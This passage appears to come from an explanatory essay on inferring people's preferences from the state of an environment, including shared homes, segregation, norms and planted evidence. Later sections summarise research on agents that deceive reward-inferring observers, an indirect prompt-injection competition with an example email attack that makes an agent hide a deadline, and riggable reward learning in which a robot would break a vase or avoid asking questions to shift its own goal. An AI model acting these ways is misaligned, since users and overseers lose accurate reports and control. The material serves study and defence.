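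Bob and Carol may not compromise. If each of them resets the dial on coming home, it will be at 18 or 24, depending on who came home last. A month's log with half the days at 18 and half at 24 would be good evidence that two people live there, if the observer considers that possibility. If the observer can consider only one person, its best fit is a very error-prone person who prefers 21, with a β one sixth of the true value.

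### Power that looks like preference

Now suppose Carol works from home and Bob is usually out. If they choose the setting that causes the least total discomfort over the hours each is home, the dial will be at the average of 18 and 24, weighted by those hours.

| Situation | Dial | Temperature the one-actor observer thinks the occupant prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Both are home equally often | 21 | 21 |
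| Carol is home twice as much as Bob | 22 | 22 |
| Carol is home five times as much as Bob | 23 | 23 |
| Only Carol has the app that controls the heating | 24 | 24 |
| Only Bob has the app | 18 | 18 |

Bob and Carol want the same temperatures in every row. Only the weight given to each person's wish changes, so the observer is measuring power and treating it as preference. A robot that then works to maintain the inferred temperature helps whoever already had more power. Carol could also turn the dial up just before the robot arrives, if she knows the robot will read the setting.

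It is also hard to infer people's wishes from a thermostat setting. A setting of 21 could come from two people who both want 21, or from someone who wants 20 and a flatmate who wants 24 but is home only a third as much. The observer has one number and three unknowns, the two wishes and their relative weight.

Thermostat settings in real homes are the result of this kind of negotiation. For *Thermostat wars?*, Sintov, White and Walpole (2019) collected 1,568 diary entries over two weeks from 112 people in shared homes in Columbus, Ohio. They sorted the discussions into agreements, compromises after a disagreement, and unresolved conflicts. Men were more likely than women to report agreements and compromises, while women were marginally more likely to report conflicts. Households were more likely to adjust the thermostat on days with an agreement or a compromise. An untouched thermostat could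 therefore mean that everyone is comfortable or that an argument was never resolved. They surveyed only one person per home because their attempts to recruit pairs failed, so they could not check whether flatmates described the same discussion differently. They also acknowledge that researchers, including themselves, often assume that a household's energy use represents the preferences of whoever fills in the survey.

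Some things in a shared home are better evidence than the dial. *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009) shows that an outsider generally can't work out the members' preferences from what a group buys as a whole, even if the group never passes up a change that would help one member without hurting another. It generally becomes possible if each member has at least one good that they don't consume. Temperature is poor evidence because Bob and Carol feel the same air. An observer could learn much more from a fan on Bob's desk and an electric blanket on Carol's chair. The theorem is about how a group's purchases respond to prices, so it doesn't guarantee that one look at a flat will reveal each person's preferences, but it does suggest looking for things that only one person uses.

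### Neighbourhoods that nobody chose

The thermostat ended up between the two temperatures people wanted, but people acting separately can also produce a result more extreme than any of them wanted, as Schelling (1971) showed in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*. His simplest model needs only pencil and paper.

1. Write a row of 70 people, 35 of them stars and 35 zeros, in random order.
2. Each person counts the four nearest neighbours on either side, and wants at least half of these eight to be the same type. In Schelling's row, 26 people started out dissatisfied.
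3. Going from left to right, each dissatisfied person moves to the nearest spot that meets this demand.
4. These moves upset eight more people, who then move in the same way. After that, everyone is content.

The row ended up as six solid blocks averaging about 12 people. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours were of their own type, although nobody had asked for more than half. Thirty of the 70 people had no neighbours of the other type. A row that alternated between stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

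An observer who assumes a single actor would treat the row as the work of one planner. If a planner who didn't care about types had placed the 70 people at random, the chance of six or fewer blocks would be less than one in a hundred trillion. The observer would therefore conclude with near certainty that the planner wanted to keep the two types apart.

Schelling then put 138 people on a board of 208 squares, where each person had up to eight neighbours and again wanted half of them to be of their own type. The average share of same-type neighbours rose from about half to five-sixths for zeros and four-fifths for stars, and the share of people with no neighbours of the other type rose from about 10% to 40%. When he moved people in a different order from the same starting position, that second share reached two-thirds. The order of moves has nothing to do with what people want, but it changed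 how strong their preferences appeared.

| What each person demanded | Neighbours of the same type for each one of the other type |
|---|---|
| About a third of neighbours the same | Less than 1.5 |
| At least half the same | More than 4 |
| Three of the same in the eight surrounding squares, with no objection to the others | About 3 |

The people in the last row only wanted some company of their own type, but they left a pattern much like the one left by people who refused to be outnumbered. An observer could not easily tell which wish had produced it.

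An observer of the model can also misjudge which group has the stronger wishes. On one board, stars demanded nearly twice as many similar neighbours as zeros did, but ended up with 2.5 similar neighbours for each different one, compared with 2 for the zeros. The gap was small because whenever a star lives next to a zero, the zero also lives next to a star. The difference in demands was clearer in the crowding, as stars filled 83% of the squares in their own areas and zeros only 63%. An observer whose features covered the mix of neighbours but not the empty squares would think the two groups almost equally choosy. When stars outnumbered zeros by two to one and both had the same mild demands, the zeros' ratio of similar to different neighbours rose fourfold, while the stars' only doubled. An observer comparing the two changes might think the minority was keener to live apart.

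The threshold for segregation depends on the model's rules. Schelling found little segregation when people demanded that about a third of their neighbors be like them, while *Emergence* (2025) describes a version in which a 30% preference is enough to produce it. Few experiments have tested the model with people. *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms* (2015) cites only one earlier experiment, a small one on the one-dimensional version.

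Schelling concluded that one usually can't infer individual motives, whether mild or strong, from such patterns. He left out organised discrimination and sorting by income, and accepted that both might matter more than his own mechanism. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) notes that government policies enforced segregation in the United States while white residents were leaving mixed neighbourhoods between the 1940s and 1970s. *The Schelling Model* (2012) goes further and says that the model has nothing to do with the origins of American segregation. An observer that found a divided city would have to learn its history, because it would be wrong to infer from the division alone that everyone had wanted it or that everyone had been fairly tolerant.

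### A lake that everyone would have saved

People can also ruin something they all value. Suppose ten people fish in a lake, and each can take an extra tonne. The tonne is worth 1 unit to the person who takes it but destroys 3 units of future fish, a loss that all ten share equally. A fisher who takes it therefore gains 1 unit and loses 0.3, so a Boltzmann-rational fisher takes it with probability 0.67. If all ten take it, the lake is empty, and each has gained 1 unit and lost 3.

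An observer who assumes there is only one actor attributes all ten extra tonnes to one person who bears the whole loss. That person would take each tonne with probability 0.12 if they cared about future fish and 0.73 if they didn't. To this observer, the empty lake therefore seems to favour indifference by about 75 million to one. The correct figure for ten separate fishers is 2.5 to one.

The same people could have left a full lake under different rules. If they voted on whether everyone may take an extra tonne, each would compare losing 2 units with losing nothing, and would vote against with probability 0.88. Voting also reduced overuse of a shared resource in an online study by Hauser and colleagues, described in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*. It did so by restraining the greedier players, provided most players were willing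 to cooperate.

People's choices also depend on who they think will benefit. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments, with 1,393 and 1,781 people, in which participants were more likely to choose a sustainable option if they believed that later members of their own group would benefit. So a depleted lake may be evidence about the voting rules or about who people expected to benefit, and only weak evidence about whether they value the fish.

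### How many people were here?

All of these mistakes begin with the assumption that one person acted. To avoid it, an observer needs to tell how many people produced a state, and there is good evidence that people can sometimes do this from very little information. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, describes three experiments, each with 40 American adults, who looked at pictures of rooms where somebody had dropped cookie crumbs.

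Each room was a seven-by-seven grid with possible goals in three of the corners and up to three doors. Some rooms also had walls. In the first experiment, participants saw 23 rooms with one pile of crumbs in each, and judged which door the person had come through and which goal they had been heading for. Participants knew that the person had gone straight from a door to a goal.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues compared the answers with a model that works much like RLSP's likelihood. For each combination of door and goal, the model takes every path between them, multiplies the path's probability by the chance that someone on it would drop crumbs at that spot, and adds up the results. Efficient paths get far more weight. The chance of dropping crumbs at the spot is zero if the path misses it, and otherwise one divided by the path's length, so someone on a five-step path through the spot is twice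 as likely to drop crumbs there as someone on a ten-step path.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the average answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also matched in rooms where the crumbs left the answer uncertain. A rival model predicted the goals from distances between crumbs, doors and corners. Its correlation was only 0.49, even though Lopez-Brau and colleagues had trained it on participants' answers.

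In the second experiment, a new group drew the path they thought the person had taken. The model was on average about 17,000 times as likely to produce these paths as a baseline that wandered at random, though people drew more roundabout routes than the model did. Each participant drew only one path per room, but the mix of doors and goals in all the drawings together predicted the answers in the first experiment with a correlation of 0.89, as we would expect if people imagine possible pasts in proportion to how likely they are.

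In the third experiment, participants saw 15 rooms, each with two piles of crumbs, and judged whether one or two people had left them. The model compared all the single paths that pass through both piles with all the pairs of paths that account for one pile each. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the answers, compared with 0.19 for the model based on distances. Because there were so few rooms, the 0.76 is quite uncertain, and the plausible range is 0.43 to 0.91. The model matched the answers least well in rooms where the evidence pointed only moderately towards one person or two. Lopez-Brau and colleagues think people found it hard to weigh the many possible single paths against the many possible pairs.

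The model started by treating one and two people as equally likely, but Lopez-Brau and colleagues say that outside an experiment this prior should depend on how often people share such places. The prior matters in Bob and Carol's flat because a single number on a dial contains no paths to count, so it is equally consistent with one occupant or two. Two names on the letterbox would show that two people live there. The experiments also don't cover disagreement, because no visitor in them got in another's way or moved another's crumbs. In a real place, some of the past actors may also be machines.

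### What everybody avoided

Once the observer knows that several people were involved, it could look for what they had in common. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task a person was doing, such as going to a particular door, and the conditions the person respected along the way, such as not breaking vases. If the people had different goals, their tasks would vary but the conditions would stay the same. The robot would then combine only the shared conditions with its own instructions, so it would not take over other people's errands or resist its instructions because following them would change the room.

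They did not test the idea, but the hallway figures show how it might work. Suppose ten residents each walked past the vase for ten days, on the way to ten different rooms, and the vase is still intact.

| What the ten residents want | Probability that the vase is intact |
|---|---|
| All ten care about it | 0.61 |
| Nine care and one is indifferent | 0.38 |
| Five care and five are indifferent | 0.06 |
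| All ten are indifferent | 0.006 |
| Nine care and one wants it broken | 0.0006 |

The observer can hardly tell whether nine or ten residents care about the vase, but can be fairly sure that none of them wants it broken. Any one of them could have broken it on any day, so it survived only because they all held back. A poster on the hallway wall is much weaker evidence about the group, because one person could have put it up alone.

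This approach works only if people's errands differ. If all ten residents use the same front door, reaching that door looks as much like a shared condition as sparing the vase does. A single state often doesn't show how much the errands differed.

### One reward for each person

The observer could instead try to infer what each person wants. In multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, researchers give each person a separate reward and usually assume that the group's behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. The inferred rewards are even more ambiguous than they are for one person. *DIML* (2026) notes that many different sets of rewards can explain the same equilibrium. *MA-UITD* (2026) uses recordings of everybody's actions, but aims only to find rewards compatible with them, not the true ones. According to *Learning Rewards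 in Strategic Games* (2026), even a complete description of how two players behave may not be enough to recover the exact reward if it covers only one fixed pair of strategies.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that watching someone in two sufficiently different groups narrows down their reward, though some ambiguity can remain if they care about the others. Suppose Bob and Carol set the thermostat to 21 in one flat, Bob and Dev set it to 19 in another, and Carol and Dev set it to 22 in a third. If everyone has an equal say, Bob must want 18, Carol 24 and Dev 20. This inference requires three flats and the assumption of equal say, and an observer that arrives in one flat has neither. It also assumes that each person cares only about their own comfort. If Bob accepts 21 because he wants Carol to be warm, the observer can't distinguish his kindness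 from her bargaining power.

*DIML* instead aims to infer the shared mechanism that turns everybody's actions into payoffs. For the flat, this would be the rule that converts two people's wishes into one temperature. An observer that knew the rule would know which row of the thermostat table applied. But the method learns the mechanism from how people adapt to one another over time, and s0 contains no record of that.

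Researchers who train AI systems on human judgements have a similar problem, because the annotators who supply the judgements disagree. A system that fits one reward to all of them may satisfy nobody or ignore a minority. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns a set of rewards without knowing which annotator belongs to which group, or how many groups there are. The method starts with many random candidate rewards and shuffles the annotators' comparisons. It then goes through the comparisons one at a time, keeping only the candidates that agree with each one and skipping any comparison that no remaining candidate agrees with. The survivor goes into the next pool. The method repeats this with new shuffles, adds small random changes to the pool, and starts again.

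If the first comparison in a shuffle is Bob choosing 18 degrees over 21, the candidate rewards that rank 21 higher drop out. If it is Carol choosing 24 over 21, the candidates that rank 21 higher also drop out, but different ones survive. Over many shuffles, the pool keeps both rewards that fit Bob's choice and rewards that fit Carol's.

In a simple test with two groups, a Bayesian method that assumes Boltzmann-rational annotators captured only one group's wishes, while the new method captured both. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tried the new method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the data had no labels showing which were which. The researchers then tested the learned rewards on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The jailbreak rate was 25.1% with the standard method and 17.6% with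 the new one, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.1%.

This method works because each comparison comes from one person, so the data preserve the conflict between people. A thermostat set to 21 blends the two wishes, and shuffling can't separate them again. Even after learning a set of rewards, the system needs some comparisons from a particular group to identify which reward belongs to that group. In the simple test, these made up 2% of the training data. The observer in the flat can't get such comparisons from the dial, but could get them by asking Bob and Carol separately.

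### Inferring norms instead of preferences

Bob and Carol may have a rule, for example that nobody moves the dial without asking. A robot that inferred the rule would not need to know what either of them wants. It would leave the thermostat alone while they are both at home, even though neither likes 21.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn a group's norms by watching its members. A newcomer assumes that the group shares some set of norms, which most members follow while pursuing their own desires. It then infers what is required and what is forbidden from who complies and who doesn't. Because the members' desires can differ, the newcomer doesn't have to find one reward that explains everyone's behavior.

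The evidence for a norm is strongest when following it is inconvenient. Suppose four flatmates have messy bedrooms but a clean shared kitchen. Judging by the bedrooms, each would clean up after themselves on only one evening in five without a rule, so the probability that all four do so on a given evening is 0.0016. If they have a rule that each follows 95% of the time, the probability is 0.81. A clean kitchen therefore seems about 500 times as likely with a rule as without one.

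But one flatmate may be cleaning up after the other three. If one in ten households without a rule has someone like that, the ratio falls to 8 to 1. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer could tell the difference by watching who washes up and what happens when someone leaves a dirty pan. A single state rarely shows a violation, and even more rarely how the others reacted to it.

Some researchers think that norms are a better target than preferences even when the preferences are known. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that adding up everyone's preferences overlooks how contested and varied human values are. They want each AI system to follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed on. The thermostat example supports their case. A robot that maximised Bob and Carol's combined comfort would still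 have to decide how much weight to give each of them, and the dial setting doesn't show whether the present weights are fair.

The state of the world shows at most what people comply with, which may not be what they agreed to. A newcomer to a city that enforces segregation by law would see most people obeying and infer a norm. People harmed by the law would obey it too, so their compliance would count as evidence for the norm.

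## Environments arranged for an observer to read

People who obey a rule they dislike are already considering how others will react. RLSP, by contrast, assumes that Alice never acts to influence what someone will conclude from her hallway. Shah and colleagues contrast their method with ones in which a designer picks a goal state to show a machine what to achieve, since no designer picks the state that a robot finds on arrival. Jeon and colleagues do treat the state as a choice, but not one that people make with the robot's later behaviour in mind.

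The assumption is reasonable as long as nobody knows that a robot will interpret the room. Once people know, some will arrange the room to help the robot and others to mislead it.

### Lessons and signals

Suppose Alice hears that a robot will take over the recycling tomorrow. To show it how, she puts one bottle in the blue bin and one newspaper in the green one. If the robot assumed the bins showed the result of 100 days of ordinary life, it would infer that she hardly cares about recycling, just as two apples in 100 steps suggested that she hardly cared about apples. If it realised she was teaching it, it would ask why she chose these two items and conclude that glass goes in the blue bin and paper in the green one.

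Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when one robot assists one person, the person has an incentive to teach it as well as possible. They also cite earlier work showing that watching someone do a task perfectly is generally not the best way for a robot to learn what that person wants. A robot that never expects to be taught misses the most efficient evidence it could get.

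People also leave objects as messages for each other. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner give the example of a small, easily moved item that marks a seat as taken. A coat on a chair doesn't physically stop anyone from sitting there, so it works only if other people realise that someone left it on purpose. If Alice leaves her coat there, an observer that ignores messages would conclude that she likes having it on that chair or that she forgot it. A robot trying to help might then hang it up, and Alice would lose her seat.

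In *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023) modelled such messages with one person who places objects in front of a path and another who decides whether to take the path. If the second person sees the objects only as obstacles, the first has to pile up enough of them to make the path not worth the effort. If the second person asks why the objects are there and is willing to cooperate, one is enough. In an experiment, Americans saw the boulders a farmer had put in front of her pomegranates and judged what she expected of hikers. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.97, compared with 0.29 for a version that ignored the trouble the boulders caused the hikers. People in the United States and the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, could both infer what an object meant without an existing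 convention.

In this model, the size of the barrier reflects how cooperative the farmer expects hikers to be. An observer therefore can't tell how much Alice wants something left alone from how firmly she has blocked the way to it. She may care as much about something behind a chair placed across a doorway as about something behind a locked door.

### Displays that hide what people want

Other people can also affect where someone puts a thing, even when the placement isn't meant as a message. A child with no one competing for a favourite toy might keep it on a low shelf, within reach, while one with a grabbing little brother might keep it on a high shelf. *Reading the room* reports that adults and children of six and seven consider both the owner's preferences and any rivals for the toy. Four- and five-year-olds could do this when predicting where an owner would put a toy, but not when interpreting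 where a toy had already been put. An observer that sees only s0 always has the second, harder task.

People may also display wishes they don't have because they fear what others will think. The economist Timur Kuran called this *preference falsification*. Suppose a campaign's supporters put its poster in their window with probability 0.6 when nobody minds either way, and its opponents do so with probability 0.01. A supporter is then 60 times as likely as an opponent to display a poster. If the neighbours start to shun any house without one, these probabilities might rise to 0.99 for supporters and 0.8 for opponents. A supporter is now only about 1.2 times as likely as an opponent to display a poster, while an opponent is 20 times as likely as a supporter to leave the window bare. An observer that doesn't know about the pressure would see a street full of posters and infer nearly unanimous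 support, even if most residents were opposed. Counting more houses wouldn't correct the mistake, because the same pressure affects all of them.

Things that visitors don't see are better evidence of what someone wants. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe how people display objects in their homes and offices to show their identity, and buy luxury goods to send messages to particular people. The books in Alice's living room may be partly for her guests, but the ones by her bed probably aren't. But if people learn that a household robot draws conclusions from their drawers and reports them to someone else, they have a reason to arrange the drawers too.

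### Carol's bedroom thermostat

When two people share a robot, each may gain by misleading it. Suppose Bob and Carol now each have a thermostat in their bedroom. The robot watches both for a week, takes each setting as that person's preferred temperature, and keeps the living room at the average. If both are honest, Bob sets 18 and Carol sets 24, so the living room is at 21. If Carol sets 30 instead, the average is 24, which is what she wants. Her best false setting is twice her preferred temperature minus Bob's setting.

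The drawback is that the bedroom is overheated while the robot watches. If being d degrees from the preferred temperature reduces comfort by d²/3 units, as assumed earlier, and if Carol spends equal time in both rooms and Bob stays honest, her best setting depends on how long each stage lasts.

| Robot watches for | Robot then controls the living room for | Carol's best bedroom setting | Living room |
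|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1 week | 24.1 | 21.1 |
| 1 week | 1 week | 25.2 | 21.6 |
| 1 week | 4 weeks | 27.0 | 22.5 |
| 1 week | 52 weeks | 29.6 | 23.8 |

If Bob expects this and sets his dial to 12 while Carol sets hers to 30, the living room ends up at 21 again, and they have both spent a week in uncomfortable bedrooms for nothing.

Fickinger and colleagues found the same kind of manipulation in a gridworld of five squares by six. Two simulated people each showed the robot a 40-step route, and the robot inferred a single reward that explained both routes and acted on it. The second person cared about two of the three features, with weights of 0.9 and 1. When the first person cared only about the feature with weight 0.9, the second did best by honestly taking the route she liked most. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which the second did not value, the best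 response the researchers' program found was a different route. It overcompensated for the first person's route in the same way as Carol's 30 degrees, and changed both the reward the robot inferred for the group and the route it then took. The program searched only for an approximate best response. The experiment shows that manipulation can benefit the person doing it, but does not measure how often it does.

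A cleverer averaging rule wouldn't solve the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem from the study of voting to cases where the demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the robot does later. In those cases, a rule that involves no chance can give everyone a best way to behave, regardless of what the others do, only if it allows just two outcomes or lets a single person decide.

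### A basket that somebody left

Outsiders may have stronger reasons to mislead a robot than flatmates do. Suppose a household robot finds a basket of apples on Alice's porch. The probability of a basket is 0.6 if she wants apples and 0.006 if she doesn't, so a basket is 100 times as likely if she wants them. But a local fruit seller has learned that robots order more of whatever they think their owners like, and leaves baskets on 10% of porches, whether or not the residents want apples.

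This basket is *planted evidence*, meaning somebody put it there to lead an observer to a particular conclusion. The observer has to include pasts in which this happened when calculating the probability of seeing a basket. If Alice wants apples, that probability is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.64. If she doesn't, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006, or about 0.105. The ratio of the two probabilities falls from 100 to about 6.

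In general, if r is the planting rate, the ratio is:

(r + (1 − r) × 0.6) / (r + (1 − r) × 0.006)

The numerator of this fraction is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the denominator is at least r. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/r, however unlikely the basket would be without planting.

| Planting rate | Likelihood ratio for the basket | Highest ratio possible for any evidence | Belief that Alice wants apples, from even odds |
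|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | no limit | 99% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 38 | 100 | 97% |
| 10% | 6 | 10 | 86% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2 | 61% |

An observer that expects no planting can become almost certain on the basis of something that anyone could have left in a minute.

More of the same evidence may not help. Suppose that whoever plants baskets always leaves ten, and that without planting, each of the ten would independently have its usual probability of being filled. The robot finds ten full baskets. Even if Alice loves apples, the probability that she would fill all ten is only about 0.006. Planting is then by far the likeliest explanation, so the ten baskets favour her wanting apples by only 1.05 to 1. An observer that expected no planting would multiply together ten ratios of 100, one for each basket, and be practically certain that she wants apples.

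The cap applies when the planting rate doesn't depend on what Alice wants. If Alice puts out a basket as a message only when she wants apples, the evidence becomes slightly stronger, at 107 to 1 for a 10% rate. If the seller plants baskets for everyone who doesn't want apples and for no one else, a basket becomes evidence that Alice doesn't want any. The observer therefore needs to know who might have arranged the scene, why, and how often people do it.

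Past experience is a poor guide to the planting rate, because the rate depends on what the observer does with the evidence. A seller has no reason to leave baskets for a robot that ignores them, but once robots start to act on them, the seller profits from each basket and will leave more. Shah and colleagues also warn that a robot acting on such evidence may carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. If the evidence was planted, a stranger may have chosen the inferred task.

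### How cheaply an agent can mislead an observer

Researchers have designed agents that hide their goals from inverse reinforcement learning, often for protection. For example, rangers who patrol a wildlife reserve don't want poachers to learn from the patrols where the animals are. The same methods show how much reward an agent must give up to fool an observer that infers wishes from behaviour.

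In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) simulated a computer network in which real agents worked among decoys. An observer tried to identify the real ones from 500 recordings of 500 steps each. In one test, the system was designed to make the observer mistake a particular decoy for the only real agent. An observer using a neural network made that mistake in all 100 runs, while the system kept 99.95% of the reward it could have earned by behaving honestly. The system also kept at least 98% of the reward when it was designed to lead the observer to any wrong conclusion, or to make a real and a false goal look equally likely. The observers did not account for possible deception.

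Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, compare concealing a goal with suggesting a false one. An agent can try to conceal its goal by behaving as randomly as possible while earning a set minimum of reward. Chirra and colleagues prove that this fails against an observer that knows how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The agent still chooses better actions more often, so the randomness acts like a lower β, and the reward the observer recovers still correctly ranks all ways of behaving.

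Suggesting a false goal worked better. Chirra and colleagues gave their agent an extra reward for staying away from what it really valued, while still requiring a minimum of true reward. With the more effective version of this method, the reward that the observer recovered had a correlation of between 0.03 and 0.30 with the true reward in three test environments. They also tested two observers that knew about the deception. Both divided the agent's behaviour into clusters and learned from only one, which the first observer picked at random and the second picked because the agent visited it most. Neither did better than an ordinary observer. Knowing about deception therefore isn't enough to undo it, though these were two simple strategies and a different one might do better.

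People identified the true reward less reliably when they watched the agents in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) than when they watched an honest agent. The radar in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) responds a little worse than it could, to keep a hostile target from working out its strategy.

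Most of these observers saw far more than a single state. Someone can mislead an observer that sees only s0 by arranging the room once, without keeping up false behaviour over hundreds of recordings.

### Instructions that AI agents find in their surroundings

Current AI agents read emails, files and web pages while they work, many of them written by people other than the user. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into such material so that the agent will follow them instead of its user's wishes. The attacker states a wish directly, whereas with the basket on the porch the agent had to infer one.

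*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check urgent emails, and a marketing email contains text meant to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

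About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only weakly more resistant, and some strategies worked on several model families. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 ones, so the figures don't measure the agents of late 2026.

Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within one turn, because the attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would know less but could try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a success rate of 0.5% would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The competition didn't test physical signs, so it gives no rate for a household robot that reads a notice on a door. It measured only what agents did, so it couldn't show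 whether they mistook the text for their user's wishes or would have followed any instruction.

In either case, the planting calculation shows that such text should count for little as evidence of what the user wants. Suppose a user who wants a message marked as read would arrange for an incoming email to ask for it one time in 1,000, while strangers send such requests one time in 100 whatever the user wants. The request is then only 1.1 times as likely to appear if the user wants the message marked as read as if they don't. More persuasive wording shouldn't change this, since a stranger can write persuasively too.

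### When the observer changes its own evidence

An observer can also corrupt its own evidence. Suppose a robot looks at the hallway every day and updates its belief about Alice from what it finds, without allowing for its own actions. The intact vase has made it 99% sure that she cares about the vase. If she does, it counts a broken vase as a loss of 300 units, so the expected loss from breaking it is 297. Walking round the vase will lose the robot only 100 units over the coming months, so sparing it seems worthwhile. But if the robot breaks the vase and then treats it as one that Alice broke, its belief that she cares falls to 28%, and the expected loss falls to 85. A robot that judges its plans by what it will believe afterwards would therefore break the vase.

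In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can push it, on average, towards one reward or another. Their example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept whatever either parent says. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child in effect chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

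They turned this into a four-by-three gridworld. The agent starts next to some money, which is worth 10 if its correct goal is to be a banker, and a stethoscope, which is worth 1 if its correct goal is to be a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. The agent treats the two goals as equally likely until it asks a parent, and the first answer determines which goal it takes to be correct. They counted the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared this agent with a *counterfactual* agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her, whether or not it actually goes.

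| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor, and the agent knows this | Asks the mother anyway, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor, and the agent knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
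| Both the same, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent avoids a question because the answer would leave it with a goal worth only 1. A household robot could have a similar reason not to look into a room that might show that Alice dislikes what it is doing.

Preventing the agent from shifting the outcome on average isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program for which a coin toss decides both which side it plays and which side it wants to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two possible goals. After a swap, the chance of each goal is still one half, but the program will play white and want black to win, or the reverse. It will choose to swap, since losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for *uninfluenceable* processes, in which the goal depends only on facts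 that the agent can't affect.

They explain the difference with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If the reward is what somebody would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so.

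RLSP infers what people want from s0, the condition the hallway was in when the robot arrived. The robot can't change s0, so it can't distort the inference by altering the hallway, though a machine that worked there earlier could have. But because s0 is fixed, the robot never learns from the hallway that Alice has since tired of the vase. The hallway as it would be today without the robot could show this, although the robot would have to predict that state. Armstrong and colleagues accept a similar drawback, because they expect that any process people can correct while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

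### Making evidence harder to fake

An observer can put more trust in evidence when faking it requires a larger sacrifice. Fickinger and colleagues study a robot that lets each person choose repeatedly among several options, and then makes a single choice for everyone. Suppose Carol's favourite dinner is worth 0.6 to her and the next best is worth 0.4. If she pretends to prefer another dinner more than a tenth of the time, she loses more than 0.02 per dinner on average. Over 30 or more dinners, she loses more than 0.6 in total, which is the most the robot's final choice could be worth to her, so pretending that often leaves her worse off. If the robot then cooks for years instead of making only one final choice, the gain from pretending outweighs the loss, as in the last row of Carol's thermostat table. The agents designed by Kim and colleagues also gave up very little reward to mislead their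 observer, so a deception that seems to require a large sacrifice may not. A sacrifice that deters someone with few resources from planting evidence may also fail to deter someone with more.

A record of who changed what helps by making planting less likely to go undetected. If a doorbell camera identifies nine in ten of the baskets that the seller leaves, a basket with no such recording favours Alice's wish by about 36 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 without the camera. But a record of who put the basket there doesn't show why. If Alice put it out to impress a neighbour, the camera would only show Alice with a basket. Records can also be too long to use. Dziemian and colleagues note that most agents keep a log of their actions, which could in principle expose an attack, but that the logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

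A planter has to do more work to produce several independent traces. If Alice picked the apples herself, the lower branches of her tree are probably bare. If a planter is only a tenth as likely to leave bare branches, seeing them strengthens the evidence to 36 to 1, as much as the camera does. Together, the camera and the branches strengthen it to about 85 to 1. These figures are based on the assumption that a planter who avoids the camera is no more likely than other planters to strip the tree. That may be true of a passing seller, but it is less likely to be true of somebody who lives in the house and could turn off the camera, pick the apples and leave the basket in a single afternoon.

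The observer can also ask people what they want. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot tell Alice when the reward it has inferred conflicts with her instructions and ask her for more information. She can then say that the basket isn't hers. But a person who put up a poster out of fear may repeat its message if a neighbour could hear the answer. And when several people share the robot, asking can be easier to exploit than watching, because people can answer falsely without giving anything up. Fickinger and colleagues prove this for three people choosing among three options by majority, with ties broken at random. Whenever someone can gain by misleading the others through their choices, they can also gain by announcing a false preference, and in a further ninth of all cases only the false announcement helps.

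## Code repositories as states left by people and machines

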